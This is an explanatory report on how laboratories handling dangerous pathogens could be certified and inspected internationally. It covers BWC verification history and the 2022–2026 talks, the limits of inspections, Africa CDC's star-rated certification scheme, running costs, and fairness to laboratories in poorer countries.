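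States would have to create a new agency, agree a budget, write a standard and recruit inspectors before it could issue any certificates. The agency would still need to coordinate with other organisations. Kazakhstan expects its proposed agency to work closely with WHO, WOAH, FAO and several other bodies, all of which would keep their existing duties. If the United States or China stayed out, the agency would have the same gap in coverage as a looser scheme and would take much longer to set up.

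In a shared arrangement, WHO, WOAH and FAO would publish a common standard. Marlow's national regulator, or a certification body it trusted, would visit the institute and decide whether it met the standard. An international panel would then review the file and could refuse to endorse the certificate. The poliovirus scheme already works roughly this way, so governments would know most of the steps.

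The scheme could begin without agreement among all states. A few countries could adopt the standard in their own law, accept one another's assessments and pay for the panel. Funders could require the certificate from laboratories elsewhere. If the panel were legally separate from WHO, an American authority could take part without the United States rejoining WHO. This is plausible because CDC already works outside WHO with other national poliovirus authorities.

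Experts have proposed versions of both models. Sabra and colleagues' survey of ideas for biosecurity governance includes decentralised oversight with overlapping authorities, on the reasoning that local controls may still work if national oversight fails. It also includes binding treaties and independent regulators with enforcement powers. The two models are compatible, and governments might later add a treaty to a shared scheme if enough of them found the scheme useful.

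The shared arrangement is weakest where a government assesses its own laboratory and sends the panel paperwork that appears to be in order. The panel should therefore be able to put a foreign specialist on the audit team and visit some laboratories itself, starting with BSL-4 laboratories. A country without a competent regulator could use a neighbour's or a regional body. A government that refused foreign visitors could still run its own scheme, but the panel should not endorse its certificates.

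### Can WHO help laboratories and police them?

WHO relies on countries to be candid with it. Suppose Marlow's director finds a cracked seal and wants advice. If WHO could withdraw the institute's certificate, the director might say nothing until the seal was repaired, or never report it. Governments might also report outbreaks to WHO more slowly if they feared that a report would bring inspectors. And if WHO's advisers had designed Marlow's procedures, WHO's inspectors would be judging their colleagues' work.

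The usual reply is to give the two jobs to different people. WHO staff could write guidance and help Marlow fix the seal, while national assessors and the independent panel decided on the certificate. The advisers would keep what they learned confidential unless the public was in immediate danger. To encourage the director to report faults, Marlow could keep its certificate if it reported them promptly and stopped the affected work. WHO already advises on laboratory safety and organises the smallpox inspections, so one body can do both jobs, at least when there are only two sites.

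This answers the worry about advisers and inspectors better than the worry about governments. A large contributor whose laboratory had failed certification could still threaten to cut its funding to WHO or press WHO to replace reviewers it disliked. Panel members would need fixed terms, and the panel's money should come from outside WHO, perhaps from fees that all participating countries pay in advance.

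## Can an inspection show what a laboratory is really doing?

Inspectors can tell fairly reliably whether a laboratory's containment works on the day they visit. They can also gather partial evidence that the laboratory does the work it declares, but they can rarely prove that the work has a peaceful purpose. A worldwide biosafety certificate would depend mainly on evidence about containment and declared work. Purpose is the concern of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), whose members have argued for more than thirty years about whether inspectors could learn anything useful about it.

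### Containment, declared work and purpose

Suppose an international panel sends four inspectors to Marlow for three days.

| Claim | What they can measure | What they can read or ask about | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The containment works | Airflow, air pressure, leaks in filters and seals, whether the steriliser kills test spores | Maintenance logs, accident reports, training records | Habits when nobody is watching, accidents nobody recorded, faults that develop later |
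| The declared work is the real work | Vials in the freezer, organisms in samples from benches and drains | Inventories, notebooks, DNA orders, staff accounts | Stocks kept elsewhere, work cleaned up before the visit, designs that exist only on a computer |
| The purpose is peaceful | Size of the equipment compared with the stated need | Funding, publications, project plans, military links | Intentions, secret instructions, later changes of plan |

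Containment is the easiest claim to check because much of the evidence is physical. An engineer can release smoke at the door of the suite and watch which way it drifts, or blow harmless particles at an exhaust filter and count how many get through. A second engineer who repeated the test should get the same result. But Marlow could repair a fault the week before the visit and let it return a month later. Tests of the building also miss much of the risk, since most recorded laboratory infections and escapes involve mistakes by staff.

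To check the declared work, the inspectors pick fifty entries from Marlow's inventory and look for the vials, which would reveal missing stock. Then they pick fifty vials from the freezer and look for the entries, which would reveal undeclared stock. They might also swab the drains for DNA and ask why a tuberculosis institute has been buying cells normally used to grow viruses. Any one of these records could be false, but it is much harder to keep a false story consistent across the freezer, the purchase orders and the memories of sixty staff.

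But a scientist could design an altered virus on Marlow's computers and send the sequence to a laboratory abroad, leaving no sample in the freezer. Sabra and colleagues warn that governance is falling behind work done in code. AI could also make samples harder to interpret. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an experiment in which scientists used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the viruses worked, and their sequences were substantially new. They pose no known danger to people, but an inspector who tested only for listed pathogens would not recognise a new one.

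Purpose is even harder to establish, because the BWC bans agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than particular organisms. The same vial can therefore be legal in one programme and illegal in another. Chan and colleagues note that weapons work and ordinary biological research often need the same materials and technology. For example, a defence laboratory that tests face masks may have to produce the same fine mist of bacteria that an attacker would want.

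Inspectors can need years to establish what a plant is for, as they did at al-Hakam in Iraq. Iraq told United Nations inspectors in 1991 that the plant was civilian, and later said it made animal feed. In 1995 the inspectors worked out that Iraq had imported tonnes more growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to culture bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons. This took about four years, even with the sweeping powers that the Security Council had imposed after a war. A certifier visiting Marlow by appointment would have no comparable powers.

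### Why counting works better for uranium

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on accounting. Uranium doesn't multiply, so every gram that enters a plant should later be in store, in the product or in the waste. The plant's operator keeps the books, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check them by weighing and analysing the material. They also seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Inspectors can therefore tolerate a gap of a few grams in the books but would be alarmed by one of several kilograms.

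No amount of bacteria missing from an inventory is small enough to ignore, because bacteria multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour could in principle have more than 16 million descendants after 12 hours. Tuberculosis bacteria divide only about once a day, so the same growth would take a little over three weeks. A technician at Marlow could scrape an invisible speck from a vial and grow it somewhere else, and the vial would still be in the freezer at almost the same weight. Someone could also grow a large illicit culture and sterilise it in an afternoon, and the inventory would balance throughout.

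Inventories still reveal missing vials and careless records. Inspectors can also account for supplies that don't multiply, as they did with Iraq's growth medium. This works best for detecting large-scale production, because the supplies for a small culture would go unnoticed among a research institute's ordinary purchases.

Chemical inspections fall between the two. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, countries declare plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit a selection of them. Many of these chemicals have civilian uses, so inspectors have the same difficulty judging a plant's purpose. But chemicals do not reproduce, and an army would need tonnes of nerve agent, so the quantities at a plant help inspectors judge what they are for. The treaty also lets a member demand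 a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. No member is known to have used this right, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

Traces are also harder to interpret in a biological inspection than in a nuclear one. A particle of highly enriched uranium on a swab is hard to explain innocently in a plant that claims not to make any. But anthrax bacteria live in soil in many countries, and a tuberculosis hospital will have tuberculosis bacteria. An inspector who finds a dangerous organism therefore often has to ask whether it is the wrong strain, in the wrong place or in too large a quantity.

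### From expert study to American rejection

The BWC came into force in 1975 with no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible ways to verify compliance from a scientific and technical standpoint. The experts reported in 1993 on 21 measures, including satellite images, searches of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring of a site. They concluded that no single measure would settle whether a country was complying, but that some combinations could provide useful evidence.

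A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. By 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had proposed a compromise text that would require governments to declare certain sites, such as biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international organisation would visit some of these sites, many chosen at random, and could investigate if a member alleged a violation.

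The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, ending seven years of negotiation, according to the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. A violator could leave its weapons laboratory off the list of declared sites or clean it before inspectors arrived. Honest countries, meanwhile, would expose their biodefence work and their companies' trade secrets. The United States had more of both to protect than most countries, given its large biotechnology industry.

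Supporters, including European governments, replied that the protocol did not have to catch every violator to be worthwhile. A false declaration would give other governments a specific statement to disprove, using defectors or intelligence as well as inspectors. A violator would have to keep its declarations consistent with one another for years, which would take more effort and make a mistake more likely. The protocol also had rules to protect confidential information. The alternative was the existing system of yearly forms, which nobody checks.

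The United States was right that visits to declared sites could not prove that a site's purpose was peaceful, but they might still have had some deterrent value. The experience in Iraq suggests that persistent inspectors can expose a false account, at least when they have strong powers. Neither side could test its predictions, because the negotiators worked by consensus and the American refusal stopped the talks.

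Without inspections, accusations remain unresolved, because even a country whose laboratories are entirely peaceful has no agreed way to demonstrate it. Russia complained to the UN Security Council in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the council did not adopt Russia's proposal for an investigation. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) reports that in April Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of running more than 300 laboratories abroad in violation of the convention. He offered no documented evidence.

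### The talks since 2022

At a conference in 2022, the BWC's members put verification back on the agenda by creating the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, which has verification as one of its seven topics. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, says in a United Nations transcript that the conference's main achievement was to break a 21-year deadlock.

The BWC Working Group has not been designing inspections. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), a text by its chair, recommended that members set up another group to do that. The new group would consider on-site and off-site methods, compulsory declarations and ways to investigate allegations quickly. It would also study how combinations of measures could strengthen the evidence, much as VEREX had suggested in 1993. It would normally report to the review conference after next, due in 2032 according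 to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

Even this modest plan is behind schedule. The working group was supposed to adopt its final report in December 2025, but when that session ended, delegates had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft, according to CBW Events. One delegation went through the text so slowly that CBW Events could not tell whether it wanted to improve the report or delay until time ran out.

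The latest session took place from 17 to 21 August 2026. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, and India wanted any arrangements to apply equally to every member. On the last day, a small group led by the Netherlands produced a compromise on what future verification talks would cover. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate said it followed the structure of the convention's own ban, covering prohibited activities, then agents and toxins, including their quantities, and finally equipment and means of delivery. The delegates accepted it. Experts in the new group would therefore have to decide what quantity of a living agent is suspicious, even though a small amount can multiply into a large one.

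By the end of the session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The talks are further from success than this figure suggests, because each agreed paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole document, and the remaining disputes are among the hardest. They include how much future work should require consensus and when countries may refuse to export biological materials and technology. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, but CBW Events found broad support for the draft among nearly all the other delegations.

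The group's last scheduled session is from 7 to 11 December 2026. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, questions whether the group made enough progress in August to finish on time. Bencini remained optimistic, but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". In that case, the next review conference, in 2027, would have little to adopt.

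Members have agreed to talk about verification and provisionally agreed on most of the agenda for further talks. They have not agreed on compulsory declarations, inspectors or a right of access. But the voluntary system has grown. By December 2025, 117 of the 189 members had submitted their yearly forms, the sixth record year in a row according to CBW Events. The additional forms give analysts more to compare, even if no one has checked them.

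### President Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001. NTI welcomed the use of advanced technology to strengthen the convention.

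Trump did not explain what the system would examine. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons, and the US government published no plan. It also submitted no working paper on the idea to the BWC talks that December.

American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their yearly forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided the question when someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would ensure that an AI verification system worked.

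The government does not appear to have published a design, budget or trial since. When the August 2026 session opened, CBW Events knew of only one working paper submitted to it, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. The reports on that week describe American interventions on wording, funding and the choice of experts, but no AI verification system.

AI could still help with some of the work by comparing a country's forms with its scientific papers, trade records and building permits in dozens of languages, which the BWC's tiny secretariat could never do by hand. If Marlow declared only tuberculosis research but its staff published on bird flu, the software could flag the mismatch for an analyst. It would be much less likely to detect a secret laboratory that published nothing and bought its supplies through another company. Members would also have to trust whoever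 built the system and chose its data, and Russia might be no more willing to accept a warning from American software than from an American official.

### Two hundred laboratories

The value of a warning from software or an inspector depends on how common violations are. In a hypothetical group of 200 laboratories, four break the rules. An inspection catches 60% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant laboratories. These rates are invented but not obviously unreasonable.

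On average, the inspectors catch 60% of the four violators, or 2.4, and miss the other 1.6. They also flag 5% of the 196 compliant laboratories, or 9.8. About four in five of the roughly 12 flagged laboratories have therefore done nothing wrong. This happens even with a 5% error rate because compliant laboratories outnumber violators 49 to 1.

A second, independent check with the same error rates can help. The panel could recheck only the flagged laboratories and act when both checks agree, or it could check all 200 laboratories twice and follow up if either check raises a flag.

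| Procedure | Flagged at the end | Correctly | Wrongly | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspection | 12.2 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Recheck flagged laboratories; both checks must agree | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Check every laboratory twice; either flag counts | 22.5 | 3.4 | 19.1 | 0.6 |

Rechecking the flagged laboratories takes about 12 extra visits, and about three-quarters of the remaining flags are correct, but it clears one violator that the inspectors had caught. Checking every laboratory twice takes 200 extra visits and misses fewer violators, but wrongly flags 19 laboratories.

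Whether the panel should act on a single flag depends on what it would do next. If it would only ask Marlow to test a filter again, a false alarm wastes an afternoon, so it makes sense to follow up every flag. If it would withdraw a certificate or accuse a government of making weapons, it should require two checks to agree first.

All this assumes that the checks fail for different reasons. If Marlow has forged its freezer log and both teams rely on the log, the second team will probably repeat the first team's mistake. In the extreme case, where any violator that fools one team also fools the other, checking every laboratory twice still misses 1.6 violators. It would be better for one team to audit the records and the other to take samples, or for the second team to arrive unannounced.

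The results are much worse for biological weapons. If one of the world's 3,515 known BSL-3 laboratories secretly made them, and inspectors visited every laboratory with the same success rates, they would wrongly flag about 176 laboratories and have a 60% chance of flagging the right one. Rechecking the flagged laboratories would leave about nine innocent ones under suspicion and reduce the chance of catching the violator to 36%. The real chance would probably be lower, because people who make weapons try harder to hide it than people who neglect a filter.

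Routine inspections are therefore better at finding ordinary safety failures, which are likely to be more common and which most laboratories have less reason to hide. To look for weapons, inspectors would need a specific reason to choose a site, such as a defector's account or a suspicious purchase. This is a good reason to give any weapons inspectorate the right to investigate allegations, which the draft protocol included but a biosafety certificate would not normally provide.

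### Secrets and managed access

Inspectors who look closely enough to catch violators will also see things that honest laboratories have good reason to hide. Suppose a company pays Marlow to store a bacterial strain for a new vaccine. The company may have spent years improving the strain, and a rival that obtained a single living cell could grow as much as it wanted. By contrast, someone who steals a sample of a chemical product can find out its composition but still has to learn how to make it.

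Inspections could also expose security secrets. A biodefence laboratory's records might show which vaccines fail or which germs a detector cannot identify. Notes from a laboratory working on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus might help someone make a dangerous virus. Inspectors from other countries could take this knowledge home, and a detailed public report could spread it further.

The usual way to protect sensitive information during an inspection is managed access, under which the site controls what inspectors see but must still help them answer their question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's detailed rules for challenge inspections, a site may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If it withholds full access,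 it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

At Marlow, the inspectors could test the company's strain inside the suite with a device that reports only whether the strain belongs to the declared species. Staff would then sterilise the sample, and nobody would leave with living bacteria or a genome sequence. This test would work better than checking for a list of forbidden organisms, because an undeclared organism would fail even if nobody had listed it. It would still miss a dangerous alteration to the declared species unless the device also tested for that alteration.

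The limits on access also protect violators, because a director could cover the one machine that mattered and call it a trade secret. Inspectors should be able to record that a site prevented them from answering a question, and the panel should not endorse a certificate if that question was essential. Inspectors could also ask for a compromise, such as letting one inspector trusted by both sides look under the cover.

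Biosafety inspectors can avoid much of this conflict. An engineer can measure airflow without reading the vaccine company's notebooks, and WHO can publish reports on the safety of the two smallpox repositories. Inspectors need more confidential information to check declared work than to check containment, and more still to judge the work's purpose. Companies and defence ministries would therefore find it easier to accept an international panel whose certificates covered only containment and a basic check on declared work.

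Practice inspections could show how well managed access works in biology. The BWC Working Group draft encourages members to run them voluntarily with industry and share the results. Organisers could hide a harmless, undeclared strain in a volunteer laboratory to see whether inspectors find it, then ask the laboratory's owner what the inspectors learned that they shouldn't have. They could also record how often inspectors flag laboratories where nothing is wrong. These measurements would begin to replace the invented error rates.

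## Can laboratories in poorer countries meet a common standard?

A few laboratories in poorer countries already meet a demanding standard. The best evidence comes from Africa CDC, the African Union's public-health agency, which aimed to certify 15 high-containment laboratories by 2025 and certified three or four. People who used the standard generally found it practical. Unsuitable buildings, a lack of money for upkeep and a very small central team seem to have slowed the scheme more than any reluctance to join it.

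A worldwide certificate would face the same problems in many places. Dickmann, Sheeley and Lightfoot (2015) point out in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* that countries where dangerous infections are common often have unreliable water and electricity and few trained staff. Countries with expensive high-containment laboratories often see far fewer of these infections.

### Standards, a checklist and stars

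Africa CDC's *Regulatory and Certification Framework for Institutions Handling High Risk Pathogens* (2022) has three parts. The first is a set of minimum standards for designing high-containment laboratories, testing them before they open and running them. The standards apply to laboratories for human, animal and plant health. The framework cites ISO 35001, the WHO laboratory manual and the WHO African office's tool for assessing BSL-3 laboratories.

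The second part is a checklist that turns the standards into items an assessor can score. The third converts the score into a rating from zero to five stars. The framework cites a WHO checklist for African clinical laboratories that uses the same scale. On that checklist, a laboratory earns its first star at 55% of the points and its fifth at 95%, although the thresholds for high-containment laboratories may differ.

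An ordinary ISO certificate is pass or fail, so a laboratory that narrowly misses it has nothing to show a funder. With star ratings, Marlow could show that it had moved from one star to three in two years, even if it still needed to improve.

Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026) note in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* that Africa CDC's certification scheme covers physical containment and laboratory safety. It has no training tier or procedure for auditing AI-based biological design or the screening of DNA sequences. Adding these would increase the workload of inspectors, who are already scarce.

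### From application to certificate

Africa CDC runs the scheme with the African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM), a professional body. ASLM's *Announcement for Application for Certification Assessments* (2022) opened it to applicants that November. If Marlow were in an African Union member state, it would fill in a form and attach six documents, which ASLM lists:

- a self-assessment, no more than 12 months old
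- a risk assessment, also no more than 12 months old
- an up-to-date biosafety and biosecurity manual
- a floor plan
- a plan for managing biological risk
- a contingency plan.

Marlow would have to send all this through a designated person at the health ministry. This gives the government a chance to help, but it could also delay a private laboratory or university that has poor relations with the ministry. One person interviewed for Africa CDC's *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention* complained that private laboratories and universities often handle dangerous materials but are rarely included in discussions.

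Much of the benefit of certification may come from the self-assessment, before any outsider arrives. Staff at a laboratory without a certificate told the evaluators that the checklist had helped them find weaknesses in their access control and waste handling.

The Uganda Virus Research Institute was the first laboratory to go through the whole process. Africa CDC sent a team of assessors, normally five or six people, who read the institute's procedures, watched practical work and listed the failings. The institute then sent documents and photographs as evidence of its corrections. Its staff recalled scoring almost 100%, well above the pass mark.

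The institute expected the certificate by September 2024 but received it in late April 2025, a delay that Africa CDC attributes to administrative problems. A seven-month delay would matter a great deal to a laboratory that needed the certificate for a grant. In the meantime, the institute could still use what it had learned. It obtained ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for its tests, and its staff called the biosafety checklist "a big stepping stone".

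The Noguchi Memorial Institute for Medical Research in Ghana had no single set of biosafety standards before it applied. Assessors visited for two days. They held an opening meeting, reviewed documents and walked through the laboratory, then delivered a preliminary report the same evening. Staff discussed the findings early the next morning, and the final report followed a day later.

Noguchi initially received three stars. One difficulty was its floor, which has joints because the building follows a Japanese earthquake-resistant design. Laboratories usually prefer seamless floors because infectious liquid can collect in gaps. Noguchi sent the contractor's explanation and other evidence, and the assessors raised its rating to four stars.

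This was sensible if Noguchi could show that staff could disinfect the joints properly. The contractor's documents would show why the joints were there, but not whether liquid could seep into them. Noguchi was still doing more risk assessments when the evaluators spoke to its staff, and the assessors had advised it on how to document that its precautions worked. A certifier that accepts local designs should ask for evidence that the precautions work before it awards the extra star.

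Several assessors also complained that two days were too few to examine a high-containment laboratory and write a good report, and one suggested four. The problem is probably that the visit is too short, not that the team is too small. Five or six assessors working for two days provide 10 to 12 assessor-days, slightly more than the nine in a typical American poliovirus audit, but having colleagues to review training records doesn't help an engineer test the ventilation any faster.

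### What the programme achieved by 2025

Africa CDC's evaluators heard from 297 people in 53 of the African Union's 55 member states between April and June 2025. The evaluation's headline figure is four laboratories "assessed and certified", 27% of the target, but a summary table lists three certified institutions and one that had only been assessed. The fourth may have been waiting for its certificate, as Uganda's institute did for months. *Africa CDC Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative* (Masuku, 2025), a July 2025 presentation by the official running the programme, gave the total as four.

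The programme made more progress on training than on certification. Africa CDC trained 45 assessors from 21 member states and 83 "implementers" from 35 states. Implementers learn the standards and prepare their own institutions for assessment. If all 45 assessors had stayed available, they could have formed seven teams of six and visited 15 laboratories in three rounds. So a lack of trained people doesn't fully explain the missed target, although some regions had few assessors and the programme struggled to retain those it had trained.

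Africa CDC had planned for five dedicated staff in its wider biosafety and biosecurity programme but had only two, who handled certification as well as training, law, partners and technical help across the continent. Of 147 survey respondents whose institutions had taken part in the programme, 34% said they had received technical support, and fewer than a third of those said it had met their needs to a great extent.

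Buildings were the other main constraint. Some laboratories prepared their staff and paperwork well but still lacked the infrastructure to pass. "The facilities are still what they are — we shall talk and talk," one participant said. Even a laboratory with well-trained technicians needs money to replace a leaking seal.

National laws have also been slow to change. African heads of state endorsed a model legal framework for biosafety and biosecurity in 2022. By 2025, according to Africa CDC, seven countries had plans to adopt it, short of a target of 12, and two were in the early stages of adopting it. Masuku counts all seven as having adopted it, which seems to overstate their progress. Without such a law, a government may have no clear power to act when a laboratory does badly in an assessment.

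It is also hard to say how much safer the certified laboratories became. Their staff described better procedures, training and waste management, and 87% of surveyed institutions found the checklist practical and relevant. But the evaluators recorded the improvement in high-risk facilities as "not fully measured" and unverified. These accounts come largely from people whose institutions benefited, and Africa CDC reviewed both the survey questions and the draft report. Scoring the laboratories again a year or two later would give much better evidence, but the countries with certified laboratories had no formal system for recertifying them.

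A survey respondent in Ethiopia said that the country had rewritten the scheme's high-containment checklist for BSL-2 laboratories and used it to certify 16 of them. If this single report is right, the national programme certified about four times as many laboratories as the continental one, though BSL-2 laboratories need much less equipment. Certifying them is relevant to Undheim's concern about teams that take on work beyond their facilities, and a national scheme can do so without flying in assessors from abroad.

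### Why country scores say little about the programme

Africa CDC also hoped to improve countries' results in Joint External Evaluations (JEEs), which WHO organises to measure how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies. A country first assesses itself, and then outside experts review the evidence with its officials. Each item gets a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (capacity the country can sustain). A 3 means the country has developed the capacity, though it may not yet work everywhere or have secure funding.

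The programme's target was for all 55 member states to score at least 3 on both items about biosafety and biosecurity. Three states (5%) did so in 2021 and five (9%) in 2025.

This is weak evidence about whether the programme worked. Only two more countries reached the target, and WHO, the West African Health Organisation and a British aid programme called the Fleming Fund were also helping countries to improve. Nobody compared the countries that received the most support with similar countries that received little. JEEs are voluntary and usually several years apart, so a country may have improved since its last score. The percentage is out of all 55 states, so a country without a recent evaluation counts as not having reached the target.

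JEE scores also describe national systems rather than individual laboratories. Uganda's institute could rebuild its waste system without changing the national score, and a country could raise its score by passing a good law while its laboratories carried on as before. A certifier should therefore not use a JEE score as a substitute for visiting a laboratory.

Governments' own reports to WHO are much more favorable. The number of African states reporting at least the third of five levels for laboratory biosafety and biosecurity rose from 16 in 2021 to 29 in 2025. Some of the gap between 29 and five must come from differences in timing and in the questions used in the two systems. Governments may also rate themselves more generously than outsiders do.

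### The cost of keeping a laboratory safe

The price of a BSL-3 laboratory depends so heavily on its size, its climate and the local electricity supply that a single global figure would be misleading. The types of running costs are more predictable, and these costs continue long after the laboratory opens.

Electricity is often the most obvious cost. Fans draw air into a BSL-3 suite and push it out, usually without recirculating it, so in a hot country the cooling system has to treat a constant stream of outdoor air. Suppose a suite has a floor area of 100 square metres and a three-metre ceiling, and its air changes 12 times an hour. The system must move 3,600 cubic metres an hour, day and night. If the fans and cooling draw 15 kilowatts on average, they use about 131,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs nearly $20,000 at 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour. If the mains supply fails for a tenth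 of the year and generator power costs 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill rises to about $23,000, excluding the cost of buying and servicing the generator.

These figures are invented. Even if the extra $3,000 is manageable, Marlow also needs batteries or a procedure for stopping work safely, because a generator that takes thirty seconds to start can leave the suite without inward airflow for that long. An assessor who visits on a day with reliable power might miss the problem.

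Spare parts can also be hard to get. A failed fan controller may cost little compared with the building, but it can close the suite for months if the only supplier is overseas and the part gets stuck in customs. Marlow could keep spares, but that would leave less money for patients' tests. A simpler design with parts that local firms can repair may be safer than a more advanced one that nobody nearby understands.

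Ventilated cabinets need testing at least once a year, and again after a move or major repair. A technician with calibrated instruments measures the airflow and checks the filters for leaks. If a visit from abroad costs $6,000 and Marlow has three cabinets, it pays $2,000 per cabinet. If laboratories in the region share an $18,000 tour covering 60 cabinets, the cost falls to $300 per cabinet. These prices are also illustrative, but they show that sharing travel can save more than negotiating a lower price for the test.

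Africa CDC's regional programme trains people for this work, with separate courses on cabinets, waste, managing biological risk and maintaining high-containment laboratories. By 2025, 315 people had completed the first level, which is mostly classroom teaching, and 45 had started the practical second level. Ngailo reports in *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Strengthen Health Security* that the programme had trained and certified more than 650 people by 2026. ASLM's *Northern Africa Strengthens Biosafety and Biosecurity Capacity Through Regional Centre of Excellence* (2026) describes a five-day course in Algiers on the engineering of high-containment laboratories, the first at a new regional centre. A course this short may help local staff notice a fault early and describe it accurately to a repair engineer, but it will not teach them to repair a complicated ventilation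 system alone.

### Would a strict certificate be unfair?

A global certificate could harm poorer countries if funders, journals and suppliers required it. A laboratory without one might lose grants, foreign partners and access to synthetic DNA. It might have to send its outbreak samples abroad and wait for the results, while scientists elsewhere published the findings. If importers accepted tests only from certified veterinary laboratories, farmers could lose sales because an unreliable generator had kept their country's laboratory from being certified.

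Certification already affects access to research. "This certificate will help us a lot when it comes to research," said someone at a certified African laboratory, especially if a partner wanted to bring in a pathogen. Nearby laboratories without a certificate are at a disadvantage for the same reason.

Uncertified laboratories also have to deal with outbreaks. Maruta counts more than 200 public-health events involving pathogens in Africa in 2023 in *Building a safer Africa starts with Biosafety and Biosecurity*. When patients with an unknown fever arrive at a hospital, its laboratory will receive their blood even if it has no stars. Forbidding the laboratory to test the blood could delay the discovery of an epidemic and leave staff handling the same blood with less help.

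Dickmann and colleagues object to exporting what they call the "western standard" of laboratory safety, which requires costly buildings and steady resources. They would specify an outcome, such as keeping the barrier between the pathogen and the outside world intact, and let local people work out how to achieve it. Their proposal came from workshops of experts from rich and poor countries. They describe it as a draft that needs testing, and concede that it "requires thinking" rather than following a checklist. Because it relies on judgment, it is a good guide for designing a laboratory but a poor basis for a certificate, since two assessors could easily reach different verdicts on the same barrier.

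Western countries had no single standard to export. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Report on the Status of EDPLN BSL-3 in Select Countries* (2016) compared four documents that laboratories used at the time.

| Feature of a BSL-3 laboratory | WHO manual | American manual | British guidance | European Union directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof surfaces that are easy to clean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
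| Restricted access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Air flows inward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recommended |
| Hands-free sink in the laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anteroom between the corridor and the laboratory | Yes | Yes | Not specified | No |

Some of these documents have since changed, but their disagreements are useful. If European laboratories could work under a directive that did not require an anteroom, it would be hard to justify refusing a certificate to an African laboratory solely because it lacked one. The WHO Regional Office for Africa argues that simpler and cheaper arrangements can also contain dangerous pathogens and protect staff, and that countries should choose specifications they can maintain.

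The fairness objection is weaker when applied to the level of safety itself. A technician in a poor country who inhales tuberculosis bacteria does not get a milder infection because the laboratory had a small budget. People living nearby may also have less access to treatment than people near a laboratory in Paris, so it is hard to justify exposing them to a higher risk on grounds of fairness.

The fairest rule would specify the safety outcomes a laboratory must achieve rather than how it must be designed. It would also let uncertified laboratories diagnose patients during an outbreak, using precautions suited to the test, such as killing the microbe before most of the work begins. Research that grows large quantities of a pathogen or alters it can usually wait, so certification could be compulsory for that research without leaving patients undiagnosed.

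### Grades, shared assessors and paid upgrades

Star ratings could help with this, but they can also make a certificate misleading. On a checklist of 100 items worth one point each, Marlow might score 92, with eight failures that include a leaking exhaust filter and a steriliser that does not kill test spores. Another laboratory might score 78 because its training files are disorganised, though all its containment equipment works. Marlow would get the better rating even though its exhaust is more dangerous to people outside.

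A global scheme could prevent this by making some items compulsory at every grade. A laboratory that failed one of them would get no certificate, whatever its total score. The compulsory list should be short and depend on the work the laboratory does.

Each grade should also specify the work it covers. A low grade might allow Marlow to test samples in which chemicals have already killed the bacteria. A higher one might allow small cultures, and the highest might allow large ones. A lower grade would then certify less, but still accurately, and would not weaken higher certificates as long as people named the grade instead of just saying "certified".

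Laboratories may also stay at a low grade permanently. Years after the certification scheme for poliovirus facilities began, most still had only the entry-level certificate or none. Lower grades should expire if the laboratory doesn't upgrade by an agreed date. That date should be extended if a promised grant or part fails to arrive, because it would be unreasonable to punish a laboratory for a donor's delay.

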